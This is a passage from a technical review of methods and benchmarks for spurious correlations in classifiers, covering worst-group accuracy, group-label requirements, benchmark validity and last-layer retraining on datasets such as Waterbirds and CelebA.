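Real settings share many of their errors, so 24 neighbouring penalty strengths may behave more like five independent ones. The inflation also affects only the validation score, as long as the test images weren't used to choose the setting. The bigger problem is that the researcher may choose a worse model. With six images, a setting with a true accuracy of 75% scores at least as high as one with 90% in 38% of comparisons, again assuming independent errors. With 13 images this happens in 22% of comparisons, and with 133 in fewer than 0.1%.

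Shrinking the validation set lowered JTT's WGA on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, WGA fell from 86.7% with the full standard validation set to 76.0% with 5% of it, about 60 images. On CelebA, it rose from 81.1% to 82.2%, although 5% of that validation set includes only about nine blond men. Chance could explain either the drop on Waterbirds or the lack of one on CelebA.

Worst-class accuracy needs no group labels and is less noisy than worst-group accuracy. In the version of Waterbirds that Holstege and colleagues used, it would be computed from all 254 waterbirds in the validation set instead of only the 13 on land. But the other 241 are on water, so a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and still get 95% of the class right.

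### Group information in methods that use no labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues argue that supposedly unsupervised methods still depend on group information. The methods need validation labels to choose their settings. They also assume that every combination of label and attribute occurs in the training data, since giving more weight to a group has no effect if the group has no examples.

They tested the second dependence on photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object. The label is the object's shape, and the spurious attribute is its colour, one of six. In the training and validation sets, each shape appears in only two to five of the colours, while the test set contains all combinations equally often. The table gives average-group accuracy in per cent. LC is an earlier method that trains a biased network together with the main one.

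| | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test images from seen combinations | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| ERM | 31.9 | 47.7 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| Group DRO | 31.2 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 82.2 |
| JTT | 31.9 | 48.9 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| LC | 31.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 | 94.6 |
| uLA | 59.6 | 80.5 | 91.1 | 98.1 |

Most scores are close to the share of test images that come from seen combinations, which is the score a model would get if it recognised all of those images and no others. Group DRO had colour labels for every training image and still did no better than ERM. Validation labels could not have helped either, because the validation set was missing the same combinations, so a model could have perfect WGA on it and fail on every new combination.

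Only uLA improved at all four levels. With three colours per shape, it must have classified at least 61% of the images from unseen combinations correctly. The method starts from a network that has learned from images without labels, mostly by matching altered copies of the same picture. On top of this network's features, uLA fits a linear classifier for the label. Such a simple classifier tends to pick up the easiest cue, so its answer *ŷ*_bias can stand in for the attribute. The main network then trains with an adjusted score:

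$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(h_y(x)+\eta\,\log\hat p(y\mid \hat y_{\text{bias}}(x))\big)$$

Here *h_y* is the main network's own score for class *y*, *η* sets the strength of the adjustment, and *p̂* is how often class *y* occurs with the simple classifier's prediction in the training data. Suppose 95% of the images that the simple classifier classifies as waterbirds are waterbirds. With *η* = 1, the adjustment already favours "waterbird" by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for these images, so the main network gains little from learning the same cue. At test time, uLA uses *h_y* alone.

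Tsirigotis and colleagues group the validation images by true label and by the simple classifier's answer, then choose settings using the average or lowest accuracy over these substitute groups. On one version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the average over the substitute groups had a correlation of 0.82 with the average accuracy over the true groups on the test set. The correlation was 0.69 when a fully trained network replaced the simple classifier. Such a network can fit all its training data, and its answers then match the true labels too closely to reveal the spurious attribute.

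uLA used no group labels before testing and reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. This is strong evidence that group labels are not always necessary for validation. The robot-arm results are weaker evidence about the correction, because a further experiment showed that uLA's advantage there came from the pretraining. Adjusting with the true colour labels worked much better than adjusting with the simple classifier's predictions.

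Waterbirds is an unusually easy dataset to use without group labels. Its validation set is evenly split across backgrounds, so a model that recognises ducks in forests scores higher on plain accuracy. When Jo and colleagues removed all group labels from their reweighting method and chose settings by validation accuracy, WGA on Waterbirds fell only from 90.9% to 89.3%. They think the balanced validation set probably helped.

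### Estimated attributes

SSA uses the labelled validation images to train a network that predicts the attribute. It also trains this network on unlabelled images, using the network's own confident predictions as labels. The network's predictions become confident for common groups first, so SSA sets a separate confidence threshold for each group so that each contributes about the same number of images. It then runs group DRO on the predicted groups. The table gives WGA in per cent.

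| Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, all true labels | 89.2 | 88.5 | 76.6 | 69.1 |
| SSA, full validation set | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| SSA, 5% of the validation set | 87.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 |

SSA did this well even though its predicted group labels were quite poor. Using 5% of the CelebA validation set, it predicted gender correctly for 75.7% of blond men and 92.7% of blond women. If these rates hold for the whole training set, the group that SSA treats as blond men contains about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Group DRO probably works despite these errors because men make up 39% of that group, compared with 6% of all blond people, and because the women in it are also blond.

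The groups that Garg and colleagues infer are impure in a similar way. Their trees send examples that the first stage misclassifies to a "hard" branch, which received 73% of blond men. The "easy" branch kept 74% of blond women. If these rates hold on the training set, the hard branch could contain up to 5,900 women and about 1,000 men. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was still 86.1%.

Theory offers much less reassurance. *BARACK* (2022) proves a bound on the loss of the worst group when a model trains on predicted groups:

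$$\mathcal L_{\text{robust}}\;\le\;\mathcal L^{*}_{\text{robust}}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

Here *r* is the error in the predicted group probabilities, *q* is the share of the smallest group, and *n* is the number of training examples. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so *r*/*q* exceeds 1 even at an error of 1%. The bound is therefore very weak for CelebA, although SSA worked with much larger errors.

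### Wrong class labels

A wrong class label also puts an example in the wrong group, and it does more damage because the model then learns the wrong answer. Jo and colleagues flipped a random share of the training labels in Waterbirds and kept the validation labels clean. Their table of WGA, in per cent, includes JTT results from an earlier paper.

| Training labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
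|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Noise of 10% is so harmful because it causes about 350 landbirds on land to be labelled as waterbirds on land, while only about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land keep their label. Group DRO then concentrates on a group in which 87% of the labels are wrong. JTT collects misclassified examples, and the noise produces about 480 mislabelled images, twice the number of bias-conflicting ones.

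The similarity weights of Jo and colleagues largely avoid this, because a landbird labelled "waterbird" usually looks unlike the waterbirds in their reference set and so gets little weight. The method depends less than one might expect on correct labels in the validation set. Flipping 30% of the class labels in the reference images lowered worst-group accuracy to 82.5%.

Label errors confined to the rare groups are harder to detect. Jo and colleagues tested an earlier method that corrects each label using similar images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.1% when 10% of the labels in the two bias-conflicting groups were wrong, 52.9% when 40% were wrong, and 7.5% when 60% were wrong. Their own method reached 78.3% when 60% were wrong.

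### Shortcuts that nobody labelled

Even perfect group labels cover only the attributes that someone thought to label. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) uses UrbanCars, a dataset of urban and country cars in which the background and a second object are both correlated with the car's type. Corrections that reduced a model's reliance on the labelled shortcut increased its reliance on the other one. Shrestha and colleagues found the same pattern in Biased MNIST, where correcting for digit colour slightly widened the accuracy gaps for the unlabelled properties.

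Balancing the groups for one shortcut can lead a network to use another. Suppose the background and the object each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other. After a researcher balances the combinations of label and background, the background matches the label only half the time, but the object still matches it 95% of the time. The network can then rely on the object instead of the background and lose little training accuracy.

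The toy classifier shows why WGA over background groups does not detect the change. In this example, the classifier has a reliance of *r*₁ on the background and *r*₂ on the object, with a core signal of 1.5 and no offset, and a correction moves all the reliance on the background to the object. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a test set in which the object matches the label in 95% of images.

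| | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | WGA over background groups | Only the object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.8 | 87.7 | 95.5 | 38.2 |
| After | 0 | 1.8 | 96.9 | 38.2 | 38.2 |

WGA over background groups rises by 9 points, while accuracy on cars with only a misleading object falls by 57. These cars make up 5% of each background group, so their errors barely affect the group's accuracy. Splitting the objects evenly in the test set would not reveal the problem either, because WGA would still rise from 64.3% to 69.1%. Each background group averages over both kinds of object, and the gains on images with a matching object hide the losses on the rest.

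With labels for both attributes, a researcher could form eight groups. The lowest accuracy among them depends on the sum of the model's reliance on each attribute, so it would stay at 38.2% and correctly show no improvement. To see that reliance had moved from the background to the object, the researcher would have to compare accuracies for each attribute separately, as Shrestha and colleagues did for Biased MNIST.

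## Whether different benchmarks agree on which corrections work

Because a correction can remove one shortcut and leave another, papers usually report worst-group accuracy (WGA) on several datasets and often average the results. The average is useful only if the datasets measure the same ability. Psychologists who measure qualities they can't observe directly check whether two tests of the same quality give related results, a property called convergent validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) recommends this check for computational systems, along with checking whether a measure unintentionally measures something else. If WGA on Waterbirds and WGA on CelebA both measure how well a correction removes reliance on shortcuts, the corrections that do best on one should tend to do best on the other.

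### Disagreement in published scores

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used published scores from SubpopBench to calculate, for each pair of datasets, how strongly the methods' worst-group accuracy on one correlated with their worst-group accuracy on the other. The correlation was only mild between Waterbirds and CelebA, and negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds, a form of last-layer retraining called DFR, was the second worst on NICO++.

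Bell and colleagues reject the explanation that one benchmark is saturated, because the methods' scores vary about equally on both, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. But much of the spread on NICO++ could be noise. The dataset combines 60 kinds of object, plant and animal with six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, which gives up to 360 groups. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each group. At the mean WGA of 37.8%, the standard error for 50 images is 6.9 points, or 4.0 after averaging three runs with independent errors.

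When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, group DRO, resampling and focal loss (a loss designed for imbalanced data) scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on NICO++. These scores equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45, which would result if the worst group had only 15 test images and each method got five or six of them right in each of three runs. The best method, focal loss, would then have made only two more correct predictions than group DRO across all three runs.

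### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements a dataset must meet for its scores to be meaningful. ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is nothing to correct. Different methods must get different scores. The dataset's ranking of methods must also agree closely with the rankings from similar datasets, and less closely with those from dissimilar ones.

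To apply the last requirement, Bell and colleagues needed a way to tell which datasets are similar. Mutual information does not measure how easily a network can learn the label or the attribute. For example, a network given only greyscale images cannot use the colours in Colored MNIST, however well they predict the digit. Bell and colleagues therefore compared two networks, one trained with ERM and one with reweighting by group.

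Suppose the ERM network gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.20 of being a waterbird, and the reweighted network gives it 0.75. The ratio is 3.75, and its natural logarithm is 1.32. Over a whole group, the probabilities of independent examples multiply, so the logarithms add. If *p_i* is the probability that a network gives to the correct label of example *i*, the difficulty due to spurious correlation is

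$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}=\sum_{i\in\text{worst group}}\log\frac{p_i^{\text{RW}}}{p_i^{\text{ERM}}}$$

The published values are presumably averages per example, since sums over hundreds of images would be much larger. If so, reweighting multiplies the typical probability of the correct label by 3.7 on Waterbirds (*K* = 1.32) and by 11 on CelebA (*K* = 2.39), and slightly lowers it on MultiNLI (*K* = −0.15). *K* uses one trained network of each kind, so it is not a true Bayes factor, although Bell and colleagues call it one. A true Bayes factor would average over all the parameter values a model could have.

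In tests on altered datasets, *K* rose when the spurious correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA was strengthened, and when noise was added to the birds. It fell when the backgrounds were made noisy or replaced with plain grey, as it should if the background is the source of the difficulty. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97. Wrong attribute labels made *K* less able to detect the spurious correlation.

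Bell and colleagues also built two datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds uses urban and rural backgrounds, and its *K* was also 1.32. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe. A simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features could not tell the continents apart, so the continent should be useless as a shortcut. *K* for this dataset was only 0.22.

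The table shows how each dataset performed on the three requirements. The last column shows how much the correlation with another dataset's scores drops for each unit of difference in *K*, so a higher number is better. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and ImageNetBG contains images of nine kinds of object on altered backgrounds.

| Dataset | *K* | Spread of ERM's group accuracies (points) | Spread of methods' WGA (points) | Drop in agreement per unit of *K* |
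|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
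| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet only the first two. ImageNetBG fails as much because of missing labels as because of its images. SubpopBench has no background labels for it, so its "groups" are the nine classes, and equal accuracy across classes doesn't show whether a model relies on backgrounds.

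The conclusion about MultiNLI is also doubtful. Bell and colleagues note that *K* depends on the network, so values from the ResNet used for images cannot be compared with values from the BERT used for text. But only two of these datasets contain text, so the last column for MultiNLI must be based largely on such comparisons.

### What *K* takes for granted

*K* measures the effect of the spurious correlation only if reweighting changes nothing else that affects the worst group. But reweighting by group also balances the labels, which can move the decision threshold. Suppose the toy classifier with *r* = 0.5 and *b* = −1 gives each waterbird on land a probability equal to its accuracy on that group. Removing only the offset *b*, which leaves the reliance *r* unchanged, gives *K* = log(0.933/0.691) = 0.30, higher than the log(0.841/0.691) = 0.20 from removing only the reliance.

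CheXpert suggests that this happens in practice. The dataset has a rare label and almost no spurious correlation, yet its *K* is 1.35, slightly above that of Waterbirds. The close match between the reweighting and group DRO versions of *K* doesn't rule out an effect of label imbalance, because both methods balance the labels.

*K* is high on Waterbirds but not on Animals vs. Plants, although the two datasets have the same label imbalance and the same small groups. This suggests that those features alone don't produce the high value on Waterbirds, though Animals vs. Plants is also an easier task, which leaves less to gain from any correction. *K* probably reflects the background on Waterbirds and mostly something else on CheXpert.

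### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest using *K* to choose a method for a new dataset. The user would calculate the dataset's *K*, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They compared this rule with two simpler ones: using the method with the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO), or over valid benchmarks only (resampling). They used Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from different world regions, as a new dataset. LISA trains on blends of examples. The last three columns of the table give WGA in per cent.

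| Test dataset | Closest benchmark | Its best method | That method | Group DRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | Class-balanced loss | 87.4 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | Reweighting | 74.0 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.5 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | LISA | 72.3 | 75.9 | 80.0 |
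| NICO++ | MetaShift | Resampling | 35.6 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.7 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.3 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

The closest-benchmark rule was best on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. It won outright on four, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and lost by 7.7 points on MetaShift. The rule averages 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 71.5% for group DRO and 72.3% for resampling. Always choosing resampling would have done slightly better, although the averages used to pick it seem to include these same datasets.

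Calculating *K* also requires group labels and a trained reweighted network. Someone who has both can compare several corrections on their own validation data and may not need results from another benchmark. *OOD-Chameleon* automates the choice by training a classifier on many datasets with different shifts to predict which training methods suit a new dataset.

### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

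Some benchmarks may not test whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on data from some sources, such as four hospitals, and test it on another. Models that are more accurate on data from the training sources are usually more accurate on the new source too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. A harmful spurious correlation should weaken or reverse this pattern, because models that use it would gain accuracy on the training sources and lose accuracy on the new one.

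In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that the usual pattern, accuracy on the line, reveals a fault in the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, that the spurious correlation must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

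Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem using a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images with collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. If a second hospital's images also came mostly from treated patients, the model would do well there too, and a correction that removed the shortcut could lower its score. Testing on those images could then rank a failed correction above a successful one.

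Salaudeen and colleagues audited widely used datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, meaning that models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate under shift. They recommend looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic. Their finding about these benchmarks does not mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in real data. Teney, Lin and colleagues found several real-world datasets on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse under shift.

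The scoring method can also affect whether a dataset shows accuracy on the line. Three toy classifiers without an offset illustrate this. They are trained on data like Waterbirds, in which 95% of backgrounds match the bird, and the test set splits the backgrounds evenly. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Core signal *m* | Reliance *r* | Accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy under shift | WGA under shift |
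|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 97.4 | 89.9 | 81.6 |

Across the three models, each gain on familiar data comes with higher average accuracy under shift but lower WGA on the same test images. The models are therefore on the line when judged by average accuracy, which would make the benchmark look misspecified, while WGA would make it look well specified. Average accuracy hides the growing reliance on the spurious feature because the stronger core signal produces gains on the bias-aligned half of the test set that outweigh the losses from that reliance.

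### Subsets hidden inside an average

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for such losses without using group labels. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted test examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, gives every example a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to make the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the selected examples as negative as possible, with a penalty that keeps the subset near a chosen size. They then measured the correlation on models that were not used in the selection.

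On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. On wildlife photographs from a new camera location, it was 0.89 over all 6,122 images but −0.77 over a subset of 1,000. In PACS, where models must recognise objects in sketches, the correlation stayed clearly negative only for subsets of up to about 250 of the 3,929 images.

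Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect does more than collect hard images. The result was weaker but still held when the models used for selection and for testing had different architectures.

It is less certain that spurious correlations cause the reversal. Mislabelled images could produce the same pattern, since better models more often give the true answer and so are marked wrong. The control with the most misclassified images does not rule this out, because weaker models may match a wrong label fairly often. Wrong labels are very unlikely to affect most of the 55,000 X-rays, but a mislabelled minority might be enough to turn the correlation negative. The selected X-rays also differ only modestly from the rest in their recorded attributes. For example, 68% carried a label for other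 pleural conditions, compared with 61% of the full set.

WGA still averages within each group, so it can hide such subsets too, as in the earlier example with two shortcuts.

### Why the rankings differ

Some NICO++ test groups have no training images, so reweighting cannot help them. The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore probably has little to do with whether corrections remove reliance on the spurious correlation. *NICO++* (2023) compared nine datasets and found that NICO++ had the largest change between sources in how inputs look and the smallest change in how inputs relate to labels. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly predicts that methods using group information will work better on simple cues that shift strongly, as in Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, than on subtle shifts spread over many features.

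Waterbirds and CelebA both contain all four groups in training, so missing groups can't explain their disagreement. The same correction may instead solve a larger part of the problem on one dataset than on the other. Suppose the core signal is 2.5 on two datasets. An ERM model has reliance *r* = 0.5 and offset *b* = −1.2 on the first, and *r* = 1.2 and *b* = −0.5 on the second. Correction X removes the offset and correction Y removes the reliance. On the first dataset, X reaches a WGA of 97.7% and Y reaches 90.3%. On the second, the scores are reversed. Each correction has the same effect on both datasets, and WGA measures worst-group performance correctly each time, but only Y removes any reliance.

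Agreement between datasets also would not show that WGA measures whether a spurious correlation was removed. Class-balanced loss, a method designed for rare labels, was best on CheXpert and within 0.4 points of the best method on CelebA, most likely because balancing the labels improves WGA on both datasets.

Psychologists guard against this by also testing divergent validity, checking that measures of unrelated qualities are unrelated. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) does this with a kind of table introduced by Campbell and Fiske in 1959, which compares several ways of measuring each of several qualities. A researcher could score corrections on both reliance and the handling of rare labels, and measure reliance with both WGA and background swaps. Agreement between WGA and background swaps would be stronger evidence than agreement between two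 WGA scores, which share the metric's flaws.

Zhang and colleagues compared five training subsets on Waterbirds, which allows a small version of this check. Across the five resulting models, WGA correlates at 0.86 with the share of birds classified correctly on all four replacement backgrounds. With only five models, this estimate is unreliable, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.99. Some of the correlation must also come from differences in how well the models recognise birds, which affect both scores whether or not a model uses the background.

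## What last-layer retraining shows about the features that remain

The last layer of a classifier is a linear model that turns the network's features into a score for each class. Researchers can refit this layer in minutes without changing the rest of the network. If worst-group accuracy then rises, the improvement comes from weighting the network's existing bird and background features differently.

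### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version of this deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest, so that each image becomes a fixed list of features.
3. Draw a group-balanced set from the validation images, with every image of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
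4. Fit a logistic regression from the features to the labels on this set. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

Each Waterbirds draw contains 532 images because the smallest validation group has 133. The table gives WGA, then adjusted average accuracy, both in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
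|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 |
| DFR | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 |

DFR matches group DRO's worst-group accuracy and needs group labels only for the validation set. Refitting the last layer on balanced groups also moves the decision threshold. That could account for most of the gain on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, where the refit must have changed the weights on the network's features.

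### What ordinary training had already learned

Refitting the last layer can only work if the frozen features describe the bird well enough. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then testing them, without any retraining, on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives WGA in per cent.

| Training backgrounds | Ordinary test images | Grey test images |
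|---|---|---|
| Match the bird in 50% of images | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Match in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Match in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, and it misclassifies most of the worst group. But when the background is removed, it recognises birds almost as well as a network trained on grey images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the scores for a whole image are close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background, which is the assumption behind the toy classifier.

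These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which could have supplied the bird features. A second experiment avoided this by training networks from scratch on Dominoes, a dataset of images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a picture that is harder to classify, such as a car or truck, in the bottom half. The bottom picture determines the label, and the digit is the spurious attribute.

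When the digit in the top half of the image always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Blacking out the digit is a doubtful test, because an empty top half resembles a 1 more than a 0. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fitted a new linear classifier to the network's features. With 95% or 99% correlation, it classified the bottom picture almost as accurately as a network trained without digits. With 100% correlation, it still did well when the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. Ordinary training can fail to learn the core feature when the shortcut always predicts the label and is much easier to learn.

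### Features that encode the background and a score that ignores it

Let *h*(*x*) be the features of image *x*, and *w* and *b* the weights and offset of the last layer. Swapping the background behind a bird changes the features by some amount *δ*. The score and its change are

$$\text{score}=w\cdot h(x)+b\qquad \Delta\,\text{score}=w\cdot\delta$$

Retraining the last layer changes *w* but not *δ*. If the new weights give *w*·*δ* = 0, the classifier does not rely on the background, although anyone with access to the features can still read the background from them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, reports that a linear classifier fitted to an ERM network's Waterbirds features correctly identified the background for 91.4% of the worst group, about as well as a refitted last layer identifies the bird.

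So a network can match group DRO's WGA while its features encode the background as fully as before. This does not show that the correction failed, because reliance is a property of the score. But a high WGA does not show that *w*·*δ* is zero either. Suppose the last layer receives only two features, *y* + *a* and *y* + 0.5*a*, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. The core signal *m* and reliance *r* below are in units of the noise in the score, as in the toy classifier.

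| Weights on the two features | *m* | *r* | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 92.1% |
| 0 and 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 97.7% |
| −1 and 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 96.3% |

The weights in the last row cancel the background completely, but subtracting one noisy feature from another also loses some core signal. The weights in the middle row give the highest possible WGA, and they still rely on the background. Choosing weights by WGA can therefore favour weights that use the background over weights that don't, when every available feature mixes the bird with the background.

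### Corrections compared after the same refit

The threshold experiments did not show whether group DRO makes a network rely less on the background or recognise birds better. Izmailov and colleagues tested the second possibility by training networks with several methods and then giving each the same DFR refit. If group DRO had learned much better bird features, its networks should still have had higher WGA than the others after the refit. Each cell gives WGA before and after the refit, in per cent.

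| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 / 91.1 | 44.0 / 89.4 | 61.0 / 78.8 |
| Reweighting by group, stopped early | 77.4 / 90.7 | 83.7 / 89.8 | 74.7 / 77.0 |
| Group DRO, full length | 68.5 / 88.2 | 66.3 / 90.4 | 70.6 / 80.2 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7 / 89.9 | 90.6 / 91.1 | 80.4 / 77.3 |

Early-stopped group DRO led ERM by 22 points of worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds before the last layer was refit and trailed by 1 point afterward. On CelebA, its lead shrank from 47 points to 2. The best group DRO runs gained nothing from a refit, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. Early stopping made a large difference to group DRO's WGA with its original last layer but little difference after a refit. Turning off the penalty on large weights gave the lowest WGA on CelebA before a refit and the highest after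 it.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that earlier gains came mostly from weighting features better rather than learning better ones. The experiment supports this for the core feature, but its evidence about the background is weaker. Equal scores after the refit show that ERM's features were sufficient, but group DRO could have removed background information from its features and still tied with ERM.

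Pretraining mattered more than the choice of correction. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% on Waterbirds when only a new last layer was trained on that dataset. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. ConvNext Large, a larger network pretrained on a bigger dataset whose classes include many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% without this extra training and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. CelebA left more room for improvement, but a pretrained network still reached 88.3% there without such training, compared with 92.2% for the best trained network.

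Background information in a network's features is weaker evidence than is often assumed that the network learned the spurious correlation. A network trained only on ImageNet cannot have learned the correlation in Waterbirds, but its features still distinguish water from land because ImageNet contains both. In these results, training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to decode.

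The data used for the refit matter more than refitting itself. Earlier work had reported gains from refitting on held-out data as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that neural collapse explained these gains. In neural collapse, long training drives all of a class's features towards a single point on the training data but not on held-out data. They report no sign of it in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, even after more than three times the usual training.

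They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in the original training data and in the held-out data used for the refit. Refitting helped substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and refitting on less balanced data lowered worst-group accuracy. A refit at a given balance scored about the same as a whole network trained at that balance. The features stayed fixed during each refit, so the same features can support good or bad worst-group accuracy.

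### Where the corrected classifier looks

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to Waterbirds and to the task of telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. Nearly half the benign training images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and no malignant image does. To create the missing group of malignant lesions with patches, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

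| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The paper gives the improvement in worst-group accuracy as 64.4% to 85.8%, because it keeps following the group that was worst under ERM. By the usual definition WGA rises only to 77.7%, since benign lesions without a patch become the worst group. (On Waterbirds, the same convention gives 72.9% to 92.6%, while the lowest accuracy after the refit is 91.3%.)

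After the refit, patches also raise accuracy in both classes, by 18 points on benign lesions and 13 points on malignant ones. Patches should not affect accuracy if the classifier has stopped using them, and they should lower it on malignant lesions if the classifier treats every patch as a sign of a benign lesion. One possible explanation, which Le and colleagues did not test, is that the classifier can distinguish real patches from pasted ones. All the malignant patches were pasted, including those in the validation images used for the refit, so traces of the editing would indicate that a lesion is malignant.

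They looked instead at which image regions the classifier used. Each feature in the network has an activation map, which records how strongly the feature responds at each location. Multiplying each map by the feature's last-layer weight and adding the results gives a class activation map, which shows the regions that contribute to the score. In their example images of benign lesions with patches, refitting the last layer shifted activation towards the lesion, but the patch still contributed in some images.

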